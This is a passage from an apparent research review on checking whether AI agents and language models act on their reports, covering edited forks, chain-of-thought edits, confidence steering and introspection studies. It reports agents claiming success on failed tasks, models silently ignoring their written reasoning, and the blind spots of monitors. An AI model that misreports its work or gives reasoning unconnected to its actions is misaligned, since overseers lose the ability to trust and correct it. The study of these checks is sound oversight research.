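Suppose the overseer makes 12 edited forks, drawing the injected room at random from all four each time, and the agent goes to the injected room in 9 of them.

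| Injected room | Forks | Went to the injected room | Went to red instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 2 | 2 | – |
| Blue | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Green | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Yellow | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 12 | 9 | 3 |

An agent that ignored the message would match it with probability ¼ in each fork, or about 3 times in 12. The probability of 9 or more matches would be

P(X ≥ 9) = Σₖ₌₉¹² C(12, k) · (¼)ᵏ · (¾)¹²⁻ᵏ = 6,571 / 16,777,216 ≈ 0.0004

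where C(12, k) is the number of ways to choose which k forks match. As in DaxDucks, the result holds even for an agent that always goes to the same room, because the randomness comes from the overseer's draws.

So the message almost certainly had an effect, but 12 forks are too few to measure its size well. The observed rate is 75%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 43% to 95%. In all three misses, the agent went to the red room, which suggests that something besides the report was still directing it there.

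The two forks that drew "red" gave the overseer little information, since the agent was going there anyway. Drawing only from the other three rooms would avoid this. An agent that ignored the message would then match it at most one time in three, so its probability of matching 9 or more times in 12 would be at most 0.004.

It would be sensible to fix the passing score before running the check. With four rooms, an agent that ignored the message would score 6 or more about 5.4% of the time and 7 or more about 1.4% of the time. An overseer who tests many moments also has to consider how often the check is wrong overall.

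The result applies only to the moment and the variable tested. All 12 forks start from the same saved state, so running a thousand more would only measure the agent's behavior in that state more precisely. A minute later, the agent may have seen the object for itself, and it might rely on that fresh memory more than on an injected message. The result also doesn't show that the agent acts on its reported battery level.

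If the agent passes, the overseer still has to decide whether "red" is true, but can expect that correcting the report will usually change what the agent does. If the agent fails, it doesn't necessarily have to stop. The overseer can already use the unedited forks to predict what it will do next, and if they all go to the red room and do nothing harmful there, the overseer may reasonably let it continue. But the overseer is then relying on the forks, not the report, and has no reason to rely on the report later when there are no forks to consult.

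### Forks and live edits

The overseer could overwrite the working agent's report instead of using forks. This needs no simulator, but it makes the agent act on a falsehood. Three out of four random draws would send it to the wrong room. Roy and colleagues edited their agents this way, but their building was simulated, so a wrong visit only reduced the agent's reward. For an agent that issues refunds or delivers medicine, a wrong action could do real harm.

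A live edit also gives only one result per moment. By the time the overseer can try again, the agent has moved and its memory includes what happened after the first edit, so 12 live edits would test 12 different situations.

An overseer can make a live edit without introducing a falsehood by correcting a mistake in the agent's report. If the agent reports that the object is in the red room and the overseer knows it is in the blue room, the overseer can change "red" to "blue". The agent's response is a small piece of evidence about its commitment to what it reports. The overseer can't plan many of these edits, since they depend on the agent being wrong and the overseer knowing it.

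A fork needs an environment that someone can copy or replay. Déletang and colleagues write that an analyst can't simulate the alternative when no realistic simulation exists, as for an agent acting in the real world, or when the analyst has only limited access to one, as with proprietary technology. In these cases, they suggest predicting the agent's behaviour from that of similar agents, but acknowledge that nobody can test the prediction by experiment. According to *Testing Agentic Service Systems* (2026), a fork of a physical system normally starts from a digital representation of what people observed. A robot that passes in such a fork has shown commitment in a model of the building, which may lack something that would affect the robot in the real one.

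Sometimes the overseer needs to see only the agent's next action and can stop the fork before it carries that action out. *AgentSentry* (2026) describes a defence against malicious instructions hidden in material that an agent reads. The defence repeatedly recomputes the agent's next action from the original inputs and from altered ones, without side effects, and compares the results. The same approach could work for the four-room agent if its first turn showed which room it was heading for. It wouldn't work for a report that affects behaviour only after many steps.

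### Delay, cost and the choice of moments

Copying a session used to be slow. *TimeTravelContainer* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reduced the time to clone a running chip-design program from 86.5 seconds to 1.03. The copies share the original's memory, and the system duplicates only the parts that a copy changes. At that speed, an overseer could make 12 edited forks and 8 controls one after another in about 21 seconds, instead of about 29 minutes. *DeltaBox* (2026) saves the state while the agent waits for its language model to respond, so saving adds little delay.

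Running the forks can take much more computation than making them. Canale and Soulis ran 6,258 continuations, which took 39,451 agent steps, or about six each. A report that matters only much later would need longer runs. Forks can run in parallel, but the real agent has to wait for the slowest one, and the world may change in the meantime. If somebody moves the object during the wait, the forks will have tested the agent in a situation that no longer exists.

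An overseer therefore has to choose which moments to test, and irreversible actions are an obvious place to start. In a second set of experiments, Canale and Soulis had a supervising model watch each run and decide, before every irreversible action, whether to replace it. Each run had an average of 17 such actions, including refunds, cancellations and emails. At 20 forks each, checking all of them would take 340 forks per run.

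A cheaper model could do some of the choosing. A small model with publicly available weights was one of the two best supervisors, and its results were not significantly different from the other's. One of the models that diagnosed finished runs well did worse as a live supervisor, scoring 14.5 points lower on the same failures. It often intervened early by making the agent read something, but the agent could still repeat its mistake afterwards. A model's ability to explain a failure after the run is therefore weak evidence that it can pick the right moment to intervene.

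### Monitoring that only reads

Most monitoring consists of reading an agent's output without intervening. Reading the agent's own claims can be a poor way to find failures. In *CURA*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) studied an agent that operates a desktop computer. It failed 71 of 361 tasks and claimed success at the end of 64 of those failures. In 61 of the 64, it mentioned no obstacle. The agent could explicitly declare failure, but never did in about 9,100 model calls. Kumar and colleagues found no evidence of strategic deception.

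They built a monitor that also reads the agent's behaviour. At each step it combines signs of trouble, such as unusual screens, heavy use of text and phrases like "going in circles", into a score Sₜ. It then updates a running total:

Wₜ = max(0, Wₜ₋₁ + Sₜ − 0.5)

The monitor raises an alarm when W reaches a threshold. Kumar and colleagues used successful runs to choose a threshold that should keep the share of such runs with false alarms within a set limit. With that limit at 10%, the monitor caught 42.3% of the failures, typically 31 steps before the end, and raised false alarms in 6.6% of successful runs. It works without forks and doesn't change the agent.

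The monitor was best at catching failures where the agent struggled for a long time. It caught 61% of failures on tasks that used several applications, but only 22% in the web browser and none in the media player or in document editing, where the agent tended to finish quickly and confidently. When Kumar and colleagues switched to a stronger planning model without resetting the threshold, the false-alarm rate tripled.

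One document-editing task failed because the agent's plan contained wrong assumptions about style. The agent carried out the plan without any sign of trouble and scored 0.29. When the researchers gave the same agent the right content, it scored 0.99. This resembles a successful test of commitment, since replacing the plan's content changed what the agent did, although it is only one case. It also shows a limit of both reading and intervening, since neither the absence of an alarm nor a pass on the check would have shown that the plan was wrong.

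An overseer who reads an agent's report can notice that it disagrees with the agent's behaviour or, with another source of information, that it is false. But if the report matches the behaviour, the overseer can't tell from reading it whether the agent acts on it. For example, the two agents in the maze looked equally reliable until the researchers moved the pill.

Reading could still help an overseer decide when to fork. Kumar and colleagues tried something similar when they reran 70 of the failed tasks and called in a stronger model only after an alarm. The alarm went off in 38 of the reruns, and 23 of the 70 tasks succeeded. When the agent had a stronger planner from the start, 23 of the 70 also succeeded. The two arrangements provided different kinds of help, so the equal results don't show how much the alarm's timing mattered. An overseer who forked only after an alarm would also miss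 the quick, confident failures, so it would make sense to fork at some random moments too.

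## Do language models follow the intermediate results they write down?

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each new token depends on all the text before it. Any reasoning the model writes before answering is therefore both a report and an input to what it writes next. An overseer can easily run the check by stopping the model, changing an intermediate result in the text and letting it continue.

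A language model recomputes its internal activity from the edited text, so the old value doesn't stay in memory and the model doesn't need the separate memory reset that the DaxDucks agents do. But it still has the original question, and if it can work out the answer directly from that, it may do so regardless of what its reasoning contains. The question is then a side channel, like the image in a concept bottleneck with a bypass.

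Lanham and colleagues ran an early version of this check in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). They added mistakes to models' written reasoning or cut it short, and measured how much worse the answers became. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) cites this work as evidence that larger models sometimes ignore their own reasoning when they answer.

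### Edits with one right consequence

In ordinary written reasoning, it is often unclear what a changed sentence should do to the answer. Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Chain*, avoided this problem by choosing four tasks in which a fixed rule turns an intermediate structure into the answer:

- **RiceChem** (1,233 cases): the model grades a student's chemistry answer by marking each item of a rubric true or false. The grade is the number of items marked true.
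- **AVeriTeC** (178 cases): the model checks a claim by answering yes-or-no questions about it, and these answers determine whether the claim is supported or refuted.
- **TabFact** (1,252 cases): the model writes a query that tests a statement against a table, and the result of the query is the answer.
- **CRUXEval** (788 cases): the model traces a short Python function line by line, writing down the value of each variable, and then gives the function's output.

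Somov and colleagues tested twelve models with publicly available weights: six from the Qwen 3 family, three from Llama 3, two from Falcon 3 and one from Gemma 2. The smallest had 1.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and the largest, Qwen3-235B, had 235 billion. Qwen 3 models can reason at length before answering, but the researchers turned this mode off to make the comparison fair.

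One RiceChem question asks why removing each further electron from a silicon atom takes more energy. Qwen-3 8B marked seven of the eight rubric items true for one student's answer and gave a grade of 7.0. The researchers then changed one item, whether the student had correctly explained how potential energy relates to ionization energy, from true to false, and left the question and the student's answer the same. They presented the edited rubric as the beginning of the model's own reply and had the model fill in only the grade. The rubric now implied a grade of 6, and the model wrote 6.0. A model that graded the student's answer directly would have written 7.0 again.

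Let m be the structure the model wrote, y its answer and C the fixed rule. Let m\* be the edited structure and y\* the answer the model gives after the edit. The scores are then:

F_ID = share of cases where y = C(m)
F_OOD = share of cases where y\* = C(m\*)
F_Strong = share of cases where both are true

F_ID resembles correlational faithfulness, and F_OOD resembles causal faithfulness. None of the scores depends on whether the structure is right, so a model that fills in the rubric badly but adds it up correctly still counts as consistent.

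The label "OOD" here means only that someone has edited the structure, though it usually stands for "out of distribution". The questions come from the same datasets before and after the edit, so these results don't show how models behave in unfamiliar conditions.

These are the averages over the twelve models:

| Task | F_ID (before the edit) | F_OOD (after the edit) | F_Strong (both) |
|---|---|---|---|
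| RiceChem | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| AVeriTeC | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.46 |
| TabFact | 0.29 | 0.48 | 0.22 |
| CRUXEval | 0.46 | 0.30 | 0.23 |

Somov and colleagues focus on the gap between F_ID and F_Strong, which they report as around 18 to 23 points on every task except TabFact, where it is smaller. (The averages in the table give 18 to 24.) They conclude that the structures influence models as context, but that models do not reliably base their answers on them.

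The gap overstates how often models ignore edits, because F_Strong requires the model to be consistent both before and after the edit. A model that always followed the rubric but added up the points wrongly one time in ten would score 0.9 both before and after the edit. If the mistakes were independent, it would score only 0.81 on F_Strong, a gap of nine points even though it never ignored an edit. Comparing F_ID with F_OOD avoids this problem. By that comparison, the edits made little difference to consistency on RiceChem but lowered it by about 15 points on AVeriTeC and 16 on CRUXEval. On TabFact, models were more consistent with the edited queries than with their own.

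The clearest failures are on code. Qwen3-235B's answers matched its own traces in 74% of cases but the edited traces in only 17%, and its F_Strong was 0.16. Smaller Qwen models were less consistent than Qwen3-235B before the edit but often more consistent after it. The 8B model's answers, for example, matched its own traces in 55% of cases and the edited traces in 35%.

The likely reason is that the larger model can run the code itself. In an example from Somov and colleagues, a function adds 1 to its input, stores the result as y and returns y times 2. For an input of 3, the trace shows y = 4 and the output is 8. Changing the trace to y = 7 implies an output of 14. A model that continues from the edited trace writes 14, while one that works from the code still writes 8. In grading, the larger models mostly followed the edits because they have no easy way to reach the exact grade except by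 counting rubric items. Qwen3-235B scored 0.83 both before and after the edits.

### Corrupting and correcting edits

Somov and colleagues corrupted the structures that the model had written correctly, as in the silicon example, and replaced the incorrect ones with correct versions.

Most models followed corrupting edits more often than correcting ones. The difference was largest on RiceChem and TabFact and smallest on AVeriTeC. This is a problem for an overseer, who will mostly want to correct mistakes.

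However, the difference may come from the difficulty of the cases rather than the direction of the edit. The researchers could correct only cases a model had got wrong, and these are probably harder than the ones it got right. A fairer comparison would use the same cases for both kinds of edit, for example by replacing an incorrect rubric with the correct one in some runs and with a different incorrect one in others.

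### Tools, instructions and training

Somov and colleagues also tried three ways of making answers follow the structures.

They first moved the fixed rule into an external tool. On RiceChem, the model still filled in the rubric but then passed the list of true and false values to a calculator, which returned the grade. They tested this version on eight models, and in most cases the gap between F_ID and F_Strong shrank to less than 3 points. On RiceChem, two small models still had larger gaps, with 26 points for Gemma-2 2B and 18 for Falcon-3 3B.

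Somov and colleagues infer that much of the original gap arose because the models had difficulty applying the rule, although they think the larger Qwen models had been bypassing the trace on CRUXEval. The tool experiment can't show how much each explanation contributes, because with a tool the model only has to copy the structure and can't answer from the question instead. The result shows that the whole system responds to edits, much as a concept bottleneck does, but not that the model relies more on what it writes.

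The tool also reduced accuracy, much as a bottleneck does. Average accuracy fell from 0.49 to 0.28 on TabFact, from 0.59 to 0.50 on AVeriTeC and from 0.40 to 0.30 on CRUXEval, but hardly changed on RiceChem.

The ordinary prompt doesn't mention that anyone might edit the structure, so a rubric that contradicts the student's answer could look like a mistake. A more detailed prompt warned of possible edits and told the model to give the structure priority. The strongest version described the structure as the ultimate truth.

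Somov and colleagues describe the improvements as limited and inconsistent, which is true of the two 8B models they discuss. With the strongest prompt, Qwen-3 8B's F_Strong on RiceChem rose from 0.52 to 0.63, but Llama-3.1 8B's fell from 0.27 to 0.17. Some larger models gained much more on AVeriTeC, where Qwen-3 32B rose from 0.50 to 0.76 and Llama-3.1 70B from 0.59 to 0.75. Qwen3-235B improved from 0.70 to 0.86 on RiceChem but stayed at about 0.15 on CRUXEval. So instructions can help a capable model, though apparently not when it can compute the answer from the code it is given.

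(Qwen3-235B's results on AVeriTeC are hard to interpret. Its accuracy fell from 0.40 to 0.00 with the strongest prompt, far below what guessing would achieve with two possible verdicts, so it was probably not answering in the expected format.)

They also trained two models on pairs of responses, one that followed an edited structure and one that kept the original answer, marking the first as preferable. This raised Qwen-3 8B's F_Strong from 0.52 to 0.73 on RiceChem and from 0.30 to 0.37 on CRUXEval. On AVeriTeC, the model's accuracy rose from 0.63 to 0.92 and its F_ID from 0.72 to 0.93, but its F_Strong fell slightly, from 0.31 to 0.29. An overseer who only compared the model's answers with its checklists would have concluded that the training worked very well.

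### Reasoning models

Qwen's reasoning mode was off, so these results don't cover models that reason at length before answering. In *RFEval*, Han, Lee and Do (2026) tested twelve such models, also with publicly available weights. They wrote a plausible but flawed argument for each of 7,186 problems, inserted it at the start of the model's reasoning and let the model continue. They counted only cases where the inserted argument disagreed with the model's own earlier view.

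A model counted as faithful only if each part of its output, both with and without the inserted argument, agreed with what came before or explained why it didn't. The insertion also had to change the conclusion of the model's reasoning or its final answer. By this standard, 49.7% of cases were unfaithful, mostly because the output was inconsistent after the insertion. For example, a model might continue from the flawed argument and then give a different answer without mentioning any flaw.

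The share of faithful cases ranged from 26.1% for Magistral-Small to 73.3% for Qwen3-32B. It was lowest for code (24.2%) and mathematics (28.1%) and highest for legal decisions (70.2%). Han and colleagues suggest that a model has to fix a mistake in mathematics or code before it can finish, which creates more opportunities for silent corrections.

Training seems to matter too. Han and colleagues compared models trained on examples with later versions that had also gone through reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct answers whether or not they followed from the reasoning. Adding reinforcement learning lowered the faithful share from 60.1% to 46.3% for MiMo-7B and from 61.4% to 50.9% for Olmo-3-7B.

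### The nearest tests on frontier models

The most capable models are mostly closed, and their developers often prevent anyone from editing the reasoning. Han and colleagues note that some systems check a signature on the reasoning text. When the researchers put the altered reasoning into a conversation instead, models often treated it as something the user had written.

In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) avoided this problem by giving models their own reasoning with one sentence removed and checking whether the answer changed. They tested 16 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, both frontier models in early 2026.

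Removing a sentence from GPT-5.4's reasoning changed its answer 0.1% of the time when it judged whether a review was positive or negative, and 8.8% of the time in mathematics. The figures were 14.8% and 4.8% for Claude Opus 4.6, and 88.3% and 87.5% for o4-mini, an older OpenAI model trained to reason. Basu and Chakraborty conclude that most general-purpose models largely don't use the reasoning they write, while models that learned to reason through reinforcement learning do.

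The o4-mini figures look unreliable. Basu and Chakraborty also showed each model a single sentence of its reasoning and checked whether it gave the same answer as before. On the reviews, o4-mini did so only 1.6% of the time, although guessing between the two possible answers would have matched about half the time. The software that extracted the answers may have missed many of them, which would also make removing a sentence seem more disruptive than it was. Han and colleagues' comparison of training stages is better evidence on reinforcement learning because it holds the underlying model fixed, and it suggests the opposite.

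A low score on this test can also mean that the reasoning is redundant. If a model gives two good reasons for calling a review negative, removing either one leaves the other. Basu and Chakraborty reject this explanation for GPT-5.4, arguing that a score of 0.1% would require at least 1,000 independent lines of reasoning. But two would be enough if each supported the answer by itself, because removing one sentence would then never change the answer.

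The result also depends on how much text is removed at a time. In *ICE* (2026), removing individual tokens from DeepSeek-R1-7B's reasoning on 50 mathematics problems gave a score of 0.13, which made the model appear to depend little on that reasoning. Removing whole steps gave a score of 0.80.

Removing a result and replacing it test different things. Cox and colleagues did both with five small models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families. In cases where a model had answered correctly, they replaced its reasoning with either an ellipsis or reasoning that contained a mistake and implied the opposite answer. The ellipsis changed at most 20% of answers in 18 of 20 combinations of model and task. But on one task, spotting anachronisms in statements about history, the mistaken reasoning changed more than half of every model's answers.

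So a model can follow reasoning that it doesn't need. The low scores for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 suggest that they can often answer without any given sentence of their reasoning, but don't show whether they would follow a sentence that had been edited.

### Edits to an agent's reasoning

Khanzadeh (2026), in *Project Ariadne*, applied the check to an agent built on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The agent wrote out its reasoning in steps and then answered a question about general knowledge, science or mathematics. Khanzadeh reversed the logic of the first step and had the agent produce the remaining steps and a new answer. Another model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, rated how similar the new answer a\* was to the original answer a, on a scale S from 0 to 1. The agent's sensitivity to the edit was then:

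φ = 1 − S(a, a\*)

Khanzadeh counted a violation when the edit was substantial but the answers were still very similar. The violation rate was 92% for general knowledge, 96% for science and 20% for mathematics. In one case, the edited first step denied that humans cause global warming, but the agent's final answer was almost the same as before, with a similarity of 0.97.

The difference between subjects fits the results on code and grading. An agent that has learned the facts about global warming can answer without its first step, but a calculation is harder to finish without the intermediate numbers. Han and colleagues found mathematics among the least faithful subjects, but they counted silent corrections as failures. Khanzadeh instead counted any sufficiently different answer as a sign of dependence, the same weak standard as in the Go study.

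The exact rates deserve little weight. Khanzadeh gives the size of the study as 500 questions in one place and 30 reasoning traces in another, with an overall violation rate of 76.7%. The three rates can't all come from 30 traces, because even allowing for rounding they would need at least 40. The task was also closer to answering questions than to acting over many steps, so the study provides little evidence about whether an agent's actions would follow an edited plan.

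### Answers computed before the reasoning

If a model doesn't take its answer from its written reasoning, it may have the answer before it starts writing. Cox and colleagues looked for such answers inside their five models, using four tasks, each with two possible answers: spotting anachronisms, judging whether a statement about sports is plausible, judging whether a social interaction is acceptable, and deciding whether a conclusion follows from its premises.

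They recorded the network's internal activity at the colon in "Let's think step by step:", just before the reasoning begins. They averaged this activity over cases where the model later answered yes, did the same for no, and took the difference:

w = μ_yes − μ_no

Cox and colleagues also used the direction w as a probe, testing whether the activity's alignment with w in new cases predicted the model's final answer. They measured this with AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen yes case scores higher than a randomly chosen no case, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. AUC was at least 0.988 for every model on the anachronism and social tasks, but only 0.69 to 0.88 on the logic task. Written reasoning also helped most on the logic task, raising the accuracy of Gemma 2 9B from 65.4% to 89.6%. The models apparently worked out more of the answer while writing on this task than on the others.

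To find out whether the models used this information, Cox and colleagues intervened. While the model wrote its reasoning and answer, they added a multiple of w to its internal activity x at every token:

x̃ = x + αw

In this technique, called activation steering, a positive α pushes the model towards yes and a negative α towards no. The control was to add a random vector of the same length, at right angles to w.

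Steering along w changed the answer more often than the control did for every model and task. With strong steering, the control still changed about half the answers, which is what would happen if the model became confused and guessed. The difference between w and the control was clearest in the two largest models, which were more resistant to random directions.

The reasoning sometimes changed to fit the new answer. In one case, a model correctly answered a question about Lionel Messi, but after steering it claimed that he was a basketball player and drew the matching conclusion. In other cases, the model stated true premises and then gave an answer that didn't follow from them, so the steering must have changed the answer by some route other than the written premises.

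Like agent B, then, a model may act on an answer it holds internally and write reasoning that has little influence on that answer. The evidence is incomplete, however, because Cox and colleagues kept steering while the model wrote its final answer. The steering may have pushed the model directly towards the words for yes or no without changing an answer it already held. They suggest stopping the steering before the final answer to help separate these possibilities, but leave this for future work.

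They also tried one model trained to reason at length. Probes could predict its answer with some success before the reasoning started, but steering rarely changed that answer, so it is unclear how far the explanation applies to reasoning models.

### Is it a fault to ignore an edited step?

Answering from the original input after someone changes an intermediate result can be helpful or a failure, depending on the case. If someone changes y to 7 in the code example and the model still answers 8, the model is correct, because the function returns 8. But a teacher might change a rubric item because the model has been too generous to a student. The teacher then wants the grade to change, even if the model would still award 7 on its own reading of the answer.

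The models in *Breaking the Chain* could not tell from the ordinary prompt whether the edit should take priority over the input. They also could not object to the edit, because the test let them write only the final answer after the edited structure. A low F_OOD can therefore include cases where a model did something sensible.

Models can also become less accurate when they follow the steps they write. On AVeriTeC, the models averaged 0.82 when they gave a verdict directly, but only 0.59 when they filled in the checklist first. *Can Language Models Learn to Reject Their Own Bad Reasoning Steps?* (2026) describes a method that lets a model reject a step it has just written and try again. Across three reasoning models and five sets of math problems, the method raised average accuracy by 5.4 to 10.1 percentage points, but the models generated 1.21 to 1.40 times as many tokens.

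That method differs from silently ignoring a step, because the rejected step is no longer part of the reasoning the model continues from. If the model leaves a bad step in place and answers as if it weren't there, a reader can't tell what the answer is based on. It would be better for the model to object openly, for example by writing that y should be 4, not 7, and then answering 8. Han and colleagues' consistency condition allows for this, but a model that returns to both its original reasoning and its original answer still fails their test, because the insertion has changed neither.

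An overseer mainly needs to know whether a correction will work when the model is wrong. In most of these experiments the model could have solved the task directly, so ignoring a false edit often led it to the right answer. If the model's direct answer is wrong, the same behavior will make it ignore a true correction. A more informative test would edit the intermediate results on problems that the model fails without written reasoning.

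An overseer who needs the answer to follow the structure can also hide the original question when the model gives its final answer. For grading, the model would see the corrected rubric but not the student's work. This prevents the model from bypassing the rubric and using the work directly, but it also removes any relevant information that the rubric leaves out.

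## Can the check be run on a reported confidence, goal or motive?

When an overseer changes an item in a grading rubric, simple addition gives the grade that should follow. It is harder to predict what an agent should do if someone lowers its reported confidence from 80% to 60%, or replaces the goal it reports. Much of the research on confidence and goals has also changed something inside the model, not the report, so it tests a different causal link. There are three such links:

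| Link | What the experimenter changes | What should change as a result |
|---|---|---|
| State to report | The internal state | The report |
| State to action | The internal state | The action |
| Report to action | The report | The action |

Roy and colleagues' check tests the report-to-action link. Evidence for the other two links doesn't establish this one. For example, if someone changed agent B's internal record from "red" to "blue", B would report "blue" and walk to the blue room, so its state would affect both its report and its action. But changing only the report wouldn't affect where B walks.

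### Steering a model's confidence

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested the state-to-action link for confidence by studying when language models abstain, or decline to answer a question. The study had four phases.

In Phase 1, four models answered 1,000 factual questions, each with four options and no way to abstain. The researchers measured confidence in two ways. Calibrated confidence is the probability that the model gave to its chosen option, rescaled to match how often such answers are right. Verbal confidence is the model's own rating on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The model gave this rating in a separate session, after seeing the question and its answer again.

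Phase 2 repeated the questions with a fifth option, to abstain, and a prompt that encouraged caution. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of them. Its calibrated confidence from Phase 1 predicted these decisions far better than question difficulty did. The model was equally likely to answer or abstain when that confidence was about 77%.

In Phase 3, the researchers intervened on the internal state of Gemma 3 27B, using activation steering. They first took questions that the model had answered correctly despite having the option to abstain. For each one, they computed a margin:

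m = (highest confidence in any of the four answers) − (confidence in abstaining)

They selected 25 questions with high margins and 25 with low margins, balanced so that neither group favoured a particular answer number. They then measured internal activity at the end of the prompt and took the difference between the two groups' averages, as Cox and colleagues did for yes and no answers. They scaled this difference, v, to 3% of the size of the activity, multiplied it by up to 2, and added it to raise confidence or subtracted it to lower it.

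On 500 new questions, Gemma abstained 28.2% of the time without steering, 66.5% with the strongest steering towards low confidence, and 7.0% with the strongest steering towards high confidence. Accuracy on the questions it answered fell from 59.2% to 53.7% between these two extremes, so the added confidence mostly made it answer questions it would otherwise have abstained on.

Phase 4 changed the decision rule instead. The prompt told the models to abstain if their confidence was below a stated threshold, which ranged from 0% to 100%. Higher thresholds made GPT-4o abstain more, but it didn't apply the rule literally. When its confidence was 80%, it was as likely to abstain as to answer at a threshold of about 46%.

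The swing from 66.5% to 7.0% is strong evidence that something in the steered state affects whether the model abstains, but it is less clear that this is confidence. The model also gave abstaining a higher probability in the low-margin group (0.27) than in the high-margin group (0.12). The vector v therefore contains a leaning towards abstaining (option 5) as well as a lack of confidence in the answers, and steering may have pushed the model directly towards or away from that option.

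Kumaran and colleagues tried to separate these explanations with a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate quantity. They attributed 67.1% of the effect to a shift of confidence between abstaining and the real answers, and 26.2% to a change in how the model turned confidence into a decision. These figures aren't shares of a whole, because a direct effect also remained and the three parts add up to about 133% of the total. (The researchers note that the parts don't add up exactly in a model of this kind.)

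The 67.1% has a more serious problem. Gemma always chose the option with the highest probability, so it abstained exactly when abstaining had a higher probability than every real answer. The intermediate quantity is the change in the gap between these probabilities, so it almost restates the decision it is supposed to explain. The steering result is better evidence than the mediation analysis.

### A rating that predicts the decision without causing it

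Verbal confidence also helped to predict abstention in all four models, even after accounting for calibrated confidence. This is surprising because the verbal ratings were worse than calibrated confidence at separating right answers from wrong ones. The two measures were modestly correlated, at about 0.3 to 0.4. Kumaran and colleagues could predict both measures by using probes on Gemma's internal activity just before it answered, and neither measure added much information beyond that activity. They conclude that both are partial readings of a richer internal state.

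But the rating could not have caused the decision in this experiment, because the models gave their ratings in a separate session and the Phase 2 prompt didn't include them. The steering doesn't show that the report affects the decision either, because it changed the internal state without involving the spoken report. Of the three links, the study supports the one from state to action but provides little evidence about the one from report to action.

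In a follow-up, *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) tested what the rating measures. A model answered a question and rated its confidence, without knowing that it would later have to choose between giving the answer to a user and abstaining. Kumaran used AUC to measure how well confidence predicted that choice and whether the answer was right. Across eight combinations of model and question set, the ten-step rating's AUC was 0.05 to 0.26 higher for the choice than for correctness. For calibrated confidence, the difference was close to zero or negative in seven of the eight.

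The ratings may therefore be more useful for predicting whether a model will stand by its answer than for judging whether the answer is right. In Gemma 4, steering along a direction specific to verbal confidence also changed whether the model later abstained. Kumaran claims that the rating and the decision reflect a shared internal state, but explicitly does not claim that the rating causes the decision. "Commitment" in his title means choosing to give the answer to the user, and a model could be committed in this sense even if its reported confidence had no effect on that choice.

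### When a reported confidence implies an action

To test the report-to-action link, an overseer would have to put the rating where the model can use it, change it, and see whether the decision changes. The new rating also has to imply a different decision. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, give a rule that makes this possible. Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer costs λ points and abstaining earns nothing. A model with confidence c should expect to earn

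c − (1 − c)λ

by answering. This is at least zero, and answering is therefore worthwhile, when

c ≥ λ / (1 + λ)

With a penalty of 4 points, the threshold is 80%, so changing a reported confidence from 90% to 60% should make the model abstain, but changing it to 85% should not.

Wang and colleagues compared models' confidence ratings with their decisions without editing either, which measures correlational faithfulness. On a set of very difficult questions with penalties of 10 or more, ten models made the decision their own confidence implied in only 12% to 62% of cases. They still answered almost every question. GPT-5-nano stated an average confidence of about 51%, although even the lowest of these penalties required about 91% to justify answering. Telling models to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

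These results are compatible with Kumaran and colleagues' findings, because a model can abstain more often when it is less confident and still choose badly for a given penalty. The prompts also differed. Kumaran and colleagues encouraged caution or stated a threshold, whereas Wang and colleagues' models had to work out a threshold from the penalty.

Wang and colleagues also applied the rule themselves, counting a model's answer only if its stated confidence was high enough. This improved all ten models' scores on the difficult questions. Here the reported confidence does determine whether an answer counts, because the researchers applied the rule instead of leaving it to the model. An overseer who needs decisions to depend on reported confidence may do better to enforce the rule in software than to hope that the model follows it.

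A test on the model itself would need the same controls as the fork procedure. Even with those controls, a model might abstain only because the number 60% appears in its context, while its internal confidence in the answer is still high.

### Causal bypassing

Suppose that training makes a model more willing to take risks, and the model then reports "I am risk-seeking". The report is accurate, and the training caused it. It might seem that the model has examined its own preference and described it. But the training could also have taught the model a fact about itself, in the same way that it learns facts about the world:

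- Training → risk preference → report
- Training → stored fact "I am risk-seeking" → report

In the second case, if the preference disappeared but the stored fact remained, the model would still report that it was risk-seeking. Researchers call this causal bypassing. The intervention changes the report by a route that doesn't pass through the state being reported, so the experiment seems to confirm that the state causes the report when it hasn't tested this.

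*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) recounts experiments in which Betley and colleagues trained models on risk-seeking choices and found that the models could describe this tendency when asked. Betley and colleagues left open whether the tendency caused the description or the training caused both.

Plunkett and colleagues used preferences that a model could hardly guess. For each fictional decision-maker, they drew five random weights between −100 and 100, one for how much the decision-maker cared about each of five attributes of an option. They then trained models on 5,000 choices that followed from these weights, without stating the weights. According to *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026), which reviews the experiment, the weights implied by the models' later choices correlated with the target weights at 0.84 and 0.87. When the models were asked how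 heavily they weighted each attribute, their reports correlated with the weights driving their choices at 0.54 and 0.50, compared with 0.10 and −0.01 for untrained models.

Because the weights were random, the models couldn't have reported them by describing ordinary human tastes. The researchers also asked for choices and reports in separate sessions, so the models couldn't work out their weights by rereading their choices. Neither precaution rules out causal bypassing, because training on 5,000 choices could have stored facts about the preferences alongside the preferences themselves. *Can LLMs Introspect?* points out that Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge this possibility.

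Atkinson and colleagues estimated how much each part of the network contributed when similarly trained models made a choice and when they described their preferences. The two tasks drew on more similar parts in models with accurate self-reports. This fits the idea that the report and the decision use the same mechanism, but the shared parts could still carry a stored fact about the preference. A stronger test would remove the preference after training, leave everything else intact, and see whether the report changes. It isn't clear how to make such a precise edit.

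Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) avoided this difficulty in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* by studying something much simpler than a preference. They trained language models to report the activity of a single artificial neuron while reading a text. Researchers know the exact value and can replace it with any other number.

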